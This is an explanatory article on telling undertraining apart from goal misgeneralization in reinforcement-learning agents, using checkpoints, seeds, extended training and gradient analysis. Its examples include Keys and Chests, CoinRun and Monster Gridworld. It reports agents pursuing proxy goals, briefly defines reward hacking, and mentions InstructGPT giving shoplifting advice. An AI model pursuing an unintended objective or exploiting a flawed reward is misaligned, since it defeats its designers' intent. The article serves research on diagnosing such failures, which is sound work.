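# Using checkpoints, random seeds and longer training to test whether an agent's odd behaviour reflects undertraining

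## What is undertraining, and how does it differ from a learned different objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward in some environment, often a game. The trained agent sometimes behaves oddly, for example by taking a long route to a target it could reach directly, or by picking up objects it has no use for. Such a detour, meaning behaviour that costs time or reward without visibly advancing the intended task, has two common explanations. One is undertraining, which means that the detour remains because the agent has not finished learning, and more of the same training would still improve its behaviour. The other is that the agent has learned a different objective, meaning a goal that predicts its competent behaviour better than the intended goal does. Researchers try to tell these apart by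 testing saved copies of the agent from successive points in training, repeating the training with different random numbers, and continuing a run past its planned end.

The distinction matters because an undertrained agent needs more training, while an agent that has learned a different objective probably needs different training situations or a different reward. More of the same training may only make the second agent better at pursuing the wrong objective.

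### The vocabulary of training

An agent acts in time steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what the agent has observed. In most of the experiments discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, such as plus one for reaching a piece of cheese. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory, usually written τ (tau), is the record of the states and actions along the way.

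Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return. The return adds up the rewards of an episode and gives later rewards less weight:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999, a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps about 90 per cent of its weight (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). A slower route to the same reward therefore yields less return, but only slightly less at this γ.

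A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training, which researchers can load later to test the agent as it was then. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as the initial parameters and the order of training situations, so two runs that differ only in their seed follow the same training procedure with different random choices. Extended training means continuing a run well past its planned end, or past the point where its reward levelled off.

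Many of the games in this research generate their levels automatically. The training distribution describes which kinds of level the agent practises on and how common each kind is. The test distribution describes the same for the levels researchers later use to evaluate it. Where the two differ, the agent can meet situations that its training never covered, and a detour that was not visible in training may appear.

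### An agent that collects too many keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which this happens. In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze and automatically picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys.

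The standard training run in these experiments lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 generated levels. The training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching because there was always another chest to open with it. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the reversed mazes, half the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them before opening the remaining chests. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests were still unopened.

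Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour in words and report that it was consistent across multiple random seeds, but they do not give the number of seeds or a detour rate. A detour rate is the share of test episodes in which the detour occurs, under a definition fixed before anyone sees the results. They plot the average return over the course of training, and it is much lower on the key-rich test levels than on the training levels. Part of that gap could arise because an agent can open only as many chests as the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. The paper gives the ratios of keys to chests but not the counts.

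Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later built their own version of the keys-and-chests task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the reversed ones. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a different maximum can't explain a difference in scores. Agents trained almost entirely on ordinary levels still did well on those and poorly on the reversed ones.

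Suppose a researcher has only seen one finished agent collect surplus keys in some key-rich mazes. She can conclude that the agent is able to navigate and pick things up, and that in these mazes it does not do what its designers wanted, but not that its objective is to have keys. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but even after their experiments they grant that other objectives may fit the same behaviour. Many of these episodes would also fit an agent that aims to collect every key and then open every chest, one that has no objective and steps towards anything that looks like a key by reflex, or one that is partway through learning when to stop collecting keys.

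### Losing the skill and losing the goal

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings can fail in two distinct ways. In a capability failure, it no longer does anything useful. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both a capability failure and a learned different objective in the same agent. The agent moves through a 3D landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. During training, it learns to follow an expert bot that takes the correct route. The capability failure appeared when the experimenters flipped the agent's observations vertically at test time, and the agent got stuck near the top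 of the map and did nothing coherent. The different objective appeared when they left the observations alone but replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept losing reward. Its total fell well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have given it 0 or 1.

A capability failure does not by itself show that an agent is undertrained. The agent with the flipped observations may have been trained thoroughly, but its training contained no upside-down images, and more of the same training would not add any. An undertrained agent, meanwhile, may look capable and still have more to learn about when to use its skills.

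Competence, meaning how well the agent carries out the task's component skills, should therefore be measured separately from the goal the agent pursues. In Keys and Chests, the skills would be finding a route, picking up a key, and opening a chest with a key in hand. Even with separate measurements, some episodes are hard to classify as either a lack of skill or a different goal. An agent that spends its time on the inventory display could be pursuing keys, but it is also failing to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one in the corner.

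### The agent-and-device criterion

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assess whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed by comparing predictions from two descriptions of it. The device description lists which output follows which input, while the agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well.

A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, while Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent than as a device, since "it wants to win at Go" is short and a mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near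 the setting" are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization on this contest. They compute the probability of a trajectory τ on the assumption that some goal-directed agent produced it, and again on the assumption that some device did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

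Here R ranges over possible reward functions, or goals, and d over possible devices. The weights η are how plausible each goal or device was before anyone watched the system. Running the device d in the environment gives the device term. A popular choice for the agent term is to make the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories that earn more reward under R are exponentially more likely.

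A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if two things hold in the new environment: the test reward is low, and on average over the policy's trajectories

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

An agent has learned a different objective if it does badly at the intended task and its behaviour is better explained by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it is an unoptimised mechanism. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by their updated weights. The updated weight of a goal R is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the observed trajectory under R.

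In a small test case, the criterion correctly separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure. Langosco and colleagues scripted four kinds of walker in a 20-by-20 grid and scored both assumptions by negative log-probability, where lower means a better prediction. For a walker that heads efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the agent assumption scored 14.1 and the device assumption 30, which puts the probability of "agent" at 0.9999. For a walker that moves at random unless it comes across a familiar path, the scores were 72 and 69, and the probability of "agent" was about 0.07.

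That check used cases with known answers. The walkers followed scripts and had not learned anything, and the devices in the comparison were very limited and reacted only to the type of square ahead and their own last move. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the two probabilities for Keys and Chests, and they concede that in large environments the calculation is intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to define.

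The choice of devices matters a great deal. If the list includes the short rule "step towards the nearest key", that rule would predict the key collector's path about as well as the goal "collect keys" does, which puts the agent in the same position as the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether to call a system an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each description.

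The other condition is low test reward. The definition makes goal-directedness formal but never specifies what counts as low, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Reward can be measured against the best possible policy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, or against an agent that acts at random, and the two comparisons may give different answers. A key collector that gathers all the surplus keys and then opens every chest 100 steps late loses under a tenth of its discounted return. One that spends the episode on the inventory display may lose most of it, so only this second agent has clearly low reward.

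Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. The requirement excludes agents that pursue something else only because the intended task has become too hard for them.

None of these conditions involves training time. They apply to the fixed policy in a single checkpoint, whereas undertraining is a claim about the policies that would come after it, so both labels can be correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer of them are left. Partway through training, the agent chopped as if its goal were to fell trees as fast as possible, and it wiped them out in most copies of the environment. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop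 sustainably. They class the middle period as goal misgeneralization, and by the definition used here the agent was also undertrained then. Since "undertraining or a different objective?" may have two true answers for a single checkpoint, a researcher who wants a single answer can ask how long the objective would last under more of the same training.

### Where a different objective came from

Goal misgeneralization presupposes a correct reward. An agent can also learn a different objective from a misspecified reward, one that reinforces behaviour the designers do not want. An agent that earns high reward by exploiting such a flaw, instead of doing the intended task, is reward hacking.

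Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization can produce behaviour that looks identical. If the designers of Keys and Chests had added a small bonus for each key to help the agent early in training, an agent that hoarded keys for the bonus would be doing what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward function. It scores highly under misspecification and poorly under goal misgeneralization. Their key collector is a case of goal misgeneralization, since surplus keys earn no reward and take time to collect.

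This test needs a reward that one can inspect, which is often unavailable outside games. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of them. But raters had instructions during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

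Whether an agent has an objective is therefore separate from where the objective came from. The origin affects both the remedy and what longer training will do, since further training on a flawed reward keeps reinforcing the behaviour that the flaw rewards.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Undertraining and a different objective do not exhaust the possibilities. Three more explanations can produce a lasting detour.

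The detour may help the agent with the intended task even though it looks wasteful. This is the least plausible explanation in Keys and Chests, because a surplus key opens nothing. It is more plausible in other environments, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where moves that look idle can give the agent's network extra steps of computation.

The odd behaviour may be an unpenalised habit, which serves no goal but persists because training never penalises it. Stepping towards every key in sight is harmless in mazes where every key will be used to open a chest, so this habit could survive training and cause trouble only when keys outnumber chests.

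Training may also have stalled, meaning that the agent has stopped improving even though a better policy exists and the reward would favour it. A stalled key collector might keep gathering all the keys first even in its training mazes, where opening chests along the way would often bring the reward sooner. Unlike an undertrained agent, a stalled one does not improve with more of the same training.

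| Explanation | Successive checkpoints | Different random seeds | Extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Detour rate falls while competence and return still rise | Runs differ in how fast the detour fades, less in where they end up | Detour fades further, towards zero |
| Different objective | Detour persists or grows more efficient as competence rises | Most runs share it if the training setup favours that goal; otherwise runs may settle on different goals | Detour persists where training gives no signal against the goal, and may fade where it does |
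| Useful detour | Detour appears or persists as return on the intended task rises | Successful runs tend to find it, or something that does the same job | Detour persists until the agent finds a cheaper way to the same benefit |
| Unpenalised habit | Detour appears at some point and then drifts, with no link to return | Presence and form vary with the luck of the run | No steady trend |
| Stalled training | Detour rate and return both flatten, with return below what is achievable | Some runs stall; others get past the same point and lose the detour | No change until something else changes, such as the amount of exploration |

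These entries are expectations that follow from the definitions, and each has exceptions. For example, a habit can recur in every run if the network's architecture favours it. Longer training cannot settle the matter alone, as the right-hand column also shows. If a detour fades, that is evidence for undertraining, but the agent may still have had a different objective for a while, as the tree-chopping agent shows. A detour that persists is compatible with all four other rows.

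The entries also depend on which mazes are used for testing. The key collector gathers surplus keys only in test mazes, because its training mazes contain no surplus, so measuring the detour rate means running every checkpoint on the same set of key-rich levels. Training between checkpoints still uses mazes where keys are scarce, and there an agent that pursues keys earns almost the same reward as one that pursues chests.

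## When does further training remove a detour?

Further training can remove a detour if the detour reduces the agent's reward and the agent faces the choice often enough during training. A short formula combines these two conditions into a single measure of the training pressure against the detour. It also explains why some detours persist at a low rate for a very long time and why others would persist through any amount of the same training.

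### The pressure against a detour

Consider an agent that repeatedly faces a choice between a direct route to a reward and a detour that reaches the same reward later. Let D be the return that the agent loses each time it takes the detour, f the average number of times per training episode that the choice arises, and p the probability that the agent currently takes the detour. If J_direct is the return it would earn by always going directly, its expected return is

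$$J = J_{\text{direct}} - f D p$$

The network does not store p itself. It outputs a number z, called a logit, which can take any value, and the sigmoid function converts z into a probability:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 gives p ≈ 0.01. Training then works by gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises expected return most steeply. Suppose that z is the only parameter and that h is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the logit changes at the rate

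$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h\,\frac{dJ}{dz} = -\,h\,D\,f\,p(1-p)$$

where t counts training updates.

If D or f is zero, the logit does not move. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the agent takes the detour half the time, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is near 0, the agent rarely receives the detour's lower return. When p is near 1, it rarely tries the direct route, so training provides little evidence that the direct route is better.

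The formula is a special case of a standard result that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for agents with any number of situations s and actions a. Each action in each situation has its own logit θ(s, a), and the gradient of the expected return V is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

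Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits the situation, with later visits discounted, and π(a | s) is the probability of the action. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Average behaviour falls short of the direct route by pD and the detour falls short by D, so the detour's advantage is −D(1 − p). Multiplying by p gives the same p(1 − p) as before. (With a separate logit for each route, the gap between the two changes twice as fast, but nothing else is different.)

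When an agent has more than two options, training can at first reinforce a detour, because it reinforces any action that earns more than the agent's current average. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for a direct route, a detour and aimless wandering. Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its average reward is 0.149, which both routes beat, and the detour's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the direct route's because the agent tries the detour more often. Training begins to push the detour down only when the average rises above 0.9. A detour that grows early in training can therefore still be a sign of undertraining.

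### What a delay costs

When the only harm in a detour is delay, D depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent chooses its route at the start of an episode, and the detour makes it reach a reward of 10 at step 14 instead of step 10. At γ = 0.99, the delay lowers the discounted return by 10 × (0.99⁹ − 0.99¹³) ≈ 0.36. At γ = 0.999, the reduction is about 0.04, so the pressure to remove the detour is about nine times weaker. At γ = 1, the delay doesn't lower the return unless the designers apply a small penalty at every step or the delay makes the agent run out of time.

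Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. both trained their agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so a few wasted steps are weak evidence that such an agent is pursuing a different goal.

### How long the detour takes to fade

Rearranging the formula gives the training time that the logit needs to fall from z₀ to z₁:

$$T = \frac{F(z_0) - F(z_1)}{hDf}, \qquad F(z) = 2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}$$

Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 108/(hDf) updates, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 905/(hDf) more. If the first drop took 200 million steps of experience, the second would take roughly another 1.7 billion.

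Once p is small, it is roughly 1/(hDft), so doubling the total training time only halves the detour rate. This slow tail also occurs when the agent makes more than one choice. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in expected return shrinks in proportion to 1/t under this kind of training, and that no better rate is possible without changing the method. How long the shortfall takes to become small depends on the problem and the starting policy.

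A low, lasting detour rate may therefore reflect slow learning. Suppose a researcher measures a rate of 1 per cent after 200 million steps, then measures again after 250 million. By the formula, p should fall to about 0.8 per cent. In 1,000 test episodes, the expected number of detours would drop only from 10 to 8. That difference is well within chance, so the detour would look permanent even though it was fading at the rate expected from undertraining.

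The curve is just as flat at the other end. An agent that starts by taking the detour 99.9 per cent of the time needs about 1,013/(hDf) updates to reach 50 per cent, and then only another 108/(hDf) to reach 1 per cent. Across successive checkpoints from such a run, the behaviour would appear fixed for most of training and then collapse fairly suddenly.

### The floor under an entropy bonus

Many training algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping the policy random so that the agent goes on trying different actions. For a choice between two routes, the entropy is

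$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. If the bonus has weight w and applies each time the choice arises, the rate of change becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\,h\,f\,p(1-p)\,(D + wz)$$

This is zero at z = −D/w, so the detour probability settles at

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(-D/w)$$

For the four-step delay at γ = 0.999 and w = 0.01, the floor is about 1.9 per cent, using the unrounded cost of 0.0396. Neither longer training nor more frequent practice can lower the floor, because the expression does not contain t or f.

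| Discount factor | Cost D of the four-step delay | Time to fall from 50% to 1%, without a bonus | Floor with a bonus of w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 300/(hf) | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 2,730/(hf) | 1.9% |
| 1, no step penalty | 0 | never | 50% |

Mei and colleagues show that training with an entropy bonus converges at an exponential rate, much faster than the 1/t rate without one. It converges to a "softmax optimal policy", which keeps some probability on every action, including inferior ones.

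The figures in the middle row resemble those Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Their reward was 10, their discount factor 0.999 and their entropy weight 0.01. But they also normalised the rewards, so the D in their algorithm was in different units, and 1.9 per cent is not a prediction for their agents.

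The floor can be much higher than that. In the Keys and Chests task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each chest is worth 1 and the entropy weight is also 0.01. If the algorithm did no rescaling, an agent would settle into taking a detour that delayed one chest by four steps about 40 per cent of the time. It could therefore often wander towards surplus keys without having keys as a goal.

A slow tail and an entropy floor can look the same over a short extension of training, but doubling the training time roughly halves the detour rate in a slow tail and leaves it unchanged at an entropy floor. Lowering w moves the floor. Making the agent always take its most probable action during test episodes removes both effects, so it can't distinguish between them.

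### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats z as a free parameter. A real network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update for one maze also changes behaviour in others. Walking towards keys leads to reward in mazes with few keys, and the updates from those mazes may raise the probability of fetching a surplus key in a maze with many. Such interference usually comes with function approximation, which means representing the policy with a network instead of a table with a separate entry for each situation. Mei and colleagues prove their results for tabular policies.

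They also assume the true gradient, whereas real algorithms estimate it from a limited number of episodes. Suppose episode returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the detour lowers the average return by 0.04. The algorithm would need about 625 detour episodes to estimate their average return to within 0.04. If the agent takes the detour in 1 per cent of episodes, that requires about 62,500 episodes in total. The updates may still point the right way on average, but noise can hide a reduction this small for a long time.

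The formula also leaves out exploration. It assumes that even a direct route with a probability of one in a million has a small influence on training, but in a finite run the agent may never try that route, and training then stalls. Also, h isn't really constant, because common optimisers rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, and a network can lose some of its ability to learn over a long run.

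The frequency f can also change, because the agent's policy partly determines which situations it meets. For example, the tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues describe met nearly bare forests only after it became good enough at chopping to create them.

For these reasons, the formula is better for comparing cases than for predicting how many steps a particular agent needs. Its clearest implication, which concerns f, is that training puts no pressure on the agent to change a choice that never arises during training, however long the run.

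### When the choice almost never arises

The time a detour takes to fade is proportional to 1/f, where f is the fraction of training episodes in which the choice arises. If it arises in one episode in a thousand, the agent needs a thousand times as much training as if it arose in every episode. If it never arises, the required time is infinite. The detour may still drift, because updates from other situations also affect the agent's behaviour in this one, but the reward does not determine the direction of the drift. Before extending a run, a researcher can estimate f by running the latest checkpoint on training levels and counting how often the choice comes up.

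Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the problem by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal, an unintended goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes a policy that is best for the proxy goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than some constant C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with returns scaled between 0 and 1.

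Training rarely finds the best policy in practice, so they assume only that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return on the intended goal there.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal on every level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, it sacrifices the intended goal and can lose at most 1, but these levels make up only a share α of training. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

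Suppose that one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and that training gets within 0.002 of the best average return. A policy that ignores the intended goal in every distinguishing level loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within that margin. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half of the largest possible return in deployment.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not whether training would find that policy or a better one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

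Longer training should help by reducing ε. A policy within ε of the best average score loses at most ε/α on average across distinguishing levels. With ε = 0.002, this bound is 0.02 if a tenth of the levels are distinguishing (α = 0.1). If only one in 1,000 is, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. If α is zero, a policy can score perfectly in training and still fail completely on distinguishing levels.

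### How many distinguishing levels are enough

To find where the threshold lies in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze tasks: Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also used 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in ordinary levels but are usually apart in distinguishing ones, where stepping on the dish ends the episode without reward.

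Ordinary training, which draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture, ran for 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents still pursued the proxy goal when fewer than about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or fewer than about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. These agents did well on ordinary levels and also scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish, so their low scores on the test did not come from a lack of skill.

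A training run of 200 million steps, with a new level every 128 steps, covers about 1.5 million levels. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent trained with the cheese placed at random in 1 per cent of levels would have seen about 15,000 such levels, and it still headed for the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. They used three random seeds per setting and evaluated the agents every 100 million steps. When 1 in 1,000 levels was a distinguishing level, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With fewer distinguishing levels, the extra training brought diminishing returns.

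That pattern roughly fits a training time proportional to 1/f. If 200 million steps are just enough for a share of 1 per cent, a share of 0.1 per cent should need about 2 billion and 0.01 per cent about 20 billion, far beyond the end of the extended runs. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from three seeds in the one task where ordinary training already did best, and nobody ran the same extension in the two tasks with a threshold of 10 per cent.

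Changing f without adding policy updates had a larger effect. The researchers compared ordinary training with methods in which a second algorithm selects levels with high regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that heads for the dish has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods replay such levels far more often than random sampling would. All methods used the same number of policy-update steps. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1 per cent, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method, which computed the best possible return exactly and made edited copies of high-regret levels, performed well in all three tasks even at a share of 1 in 100,000.

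When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, that method had nothing to copy, and only a variant that could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones worked. Picking levels by regret can also do worse than ordinary training. This happened in Keys and Chests with a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's past scores, which tend to be poor guides where chests are scarce.

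The thresholds also depend on how easily the network learns each goal, so two tasks with the same f and D can end differently. The agents in Cheese on a Dish saw the dish in six layers of their input and the cheese in only one, a deliberate choice that made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers reduced the dish to one layer, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small shares.

### Rare but expensive mistakes

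The earliest evidence that a few distinguishing levels can be enough comes from CoinRun. In the standard training levels used by Langosco and colleagues, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere at test time, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't test any share between 0 and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might be enough.

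Since an agent can hit the coin by accident, the researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so seeing the coin had some effect on them. In a replication with a different training algorithm and ten seeds, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin always at the end earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level.

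A share of 2 per cent would be enough, even though agents can keep a small detour that comes up in every episode, because the pressure to correct a behaviour depends on the product of f and D. An agent that runs past the coin forfeits a reward of nearly 10, so a 2 per cent share makes fD about 0.2. At the same discount factor, a four-step delay in every episode makes fD only 0.04, so the pressure to correct the rarer mistake is about five times as strong.

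The opposite case, a frequent choice that reduces the reward only slightly, may explain another result from Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents in mazes with the cheese somewhere in a square region around the top right corner, and varied the size of the region. With all but the smallest region, the cheese was often outside the corner, yet the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner first adds only a few steps when the cheese is nearby, and at γ = 0.999 a few extra steps barely reduce the discounted reward. The paper does not test this explanation, and an agent that had learned only to head for the general area would behave in much the same way.

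### Longer episodes instead of more training

In Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, the situations that arise vary, but all the agents are thoroughly trained. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, but if it holds a shield, the collision uses up the shield and destroys the monster. Shields themselves give no reward. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and then switch to apples.

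The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten seeds for each length, and then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. They dropped the best and the worst seed for each length and averaged the results of the rest.

In the long test episodes, the agents from 25-step training collected more shields and fewer apples than those from 200-step training, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The agents from 100-step training behaved almost exactly like those from 200-step training. Once no monsters were left, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random.

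Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the 25-step agents had played eight times as many episodes as the 200-step agents in the same number of steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so these agents hardly ever had to choose between a shield and an apple in a world without monsters, and f was close to zero. It probably wasn't exactly zero, and the agents' behaviour ended up between the intended behaviour and a constant preference for shields.

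However, episode length changes more than f. An agent can hold up to ten shields, and its input includes the number it holds. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had probably rarely held ten, so their odd behaviour in long episodes could partly be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Even so, a few billion more steps of 25-step episodes would have given them very little of the missing experience, while training on 100-step episodes provided enough to remove the excess shield-collecting.

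## How is the analysis set up and measured?

To apply these calculations to a real agent, a researcher has to measure its detour rate at many points in training and in several runs. Small choices in how she measures the rate can create a trend or hide one, so she should make most of them before she sees any results.

### Defining the detour and the test levels

The odd behaviour has to be defined precisely enough for a program to detect it. For the key collector, the definition could be that the agent leaves the shortest route to a chest and picks up a key while at least one chest is still closed and it already holds enough keys for every closed chest. This excludes walking over a useless key on the way to a chest. It also excludes hovering around the inventory display, which would need a separate count.

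Usually someone has already seen the behaviour in one agent. Including that agent would push the estimated rate up, because it was noticed for behaving oddly. It is safer to use it to define the behaviour and then measure the rate in fresh runs.

*StructRL* (2026), a paper on a new learning method, shows how to make such commitments checkable. Before each block of experiments, the researchers wrote the task, seeds, measures and decision rule into a text file. They stored the file's checksum, a short code that stops matching if anyone edits the file. They also reported departures from the plan, such as repeating a run with the same seed after it ran out of memory.

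Every checkpoint then plays the same test levels. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends stating which environments are for training and which are for evaluation, and ideally keeping the two apart. The key collector needs key-rich test mazes to show the detour and ordinary ones to test whether it can do the task it trained on. Playing 100 key-rich mazes ten times each, rather than 1,000 mazes once, also shows whether the detours are spread over all the mazes or concentrated in a few.

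The time limit on test episodes also affects the results. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The shorter limits made average performance look better and the runs look more alike, because they cut off the very long episodes of agents that got stuck. A short limit could also end a key-collecting agent's episode before the agent holds enough keys for the detour to count.

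### Which checkpoints to test

Behaviour often changes fastest early in training, and a slow tail falls in proportion to 1/t, so it makes sense to test checkpoints at doubling intervals. For a run of 200 million steps, a researcher could test at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200 million, then at 400 and 800 million if she extends the run. This schedule locates a late, sudden collapse only roughly, for example somewhere between 128 and 200 million steps. Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer resources than training, so she can save many more than she initially tests and later test the ones from that interval.

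She also needs several neighbouring checkpoints at each point, because a single one can be misleading. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a policy changes from one parameter update to the next. They studied value-based agents, which estimate the return of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the change in a state s is the probability that moves from some actions to others:

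$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|$$

If the agent always takes its top action, W is 1 when the top action changes and 0 when it doesn't. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the top action in about 9 per cent of states for one widely used agent and about 6 per cent for another. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the top action in about 5 per cent of states. Much of this churn can't have been improvement, because scores had levelled off by then.

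Churn fell when the researchers used a training method that widens the gap in estimated value between the best action and the others. This matters for detours that barely reduce the discounted return, such as the four-step delay at γ = 0.999, because the agent's value estimates for the two routes may be almost equal. Its top action could then flip between neighbouring checkpoints even if it has learned nothing new about keys.

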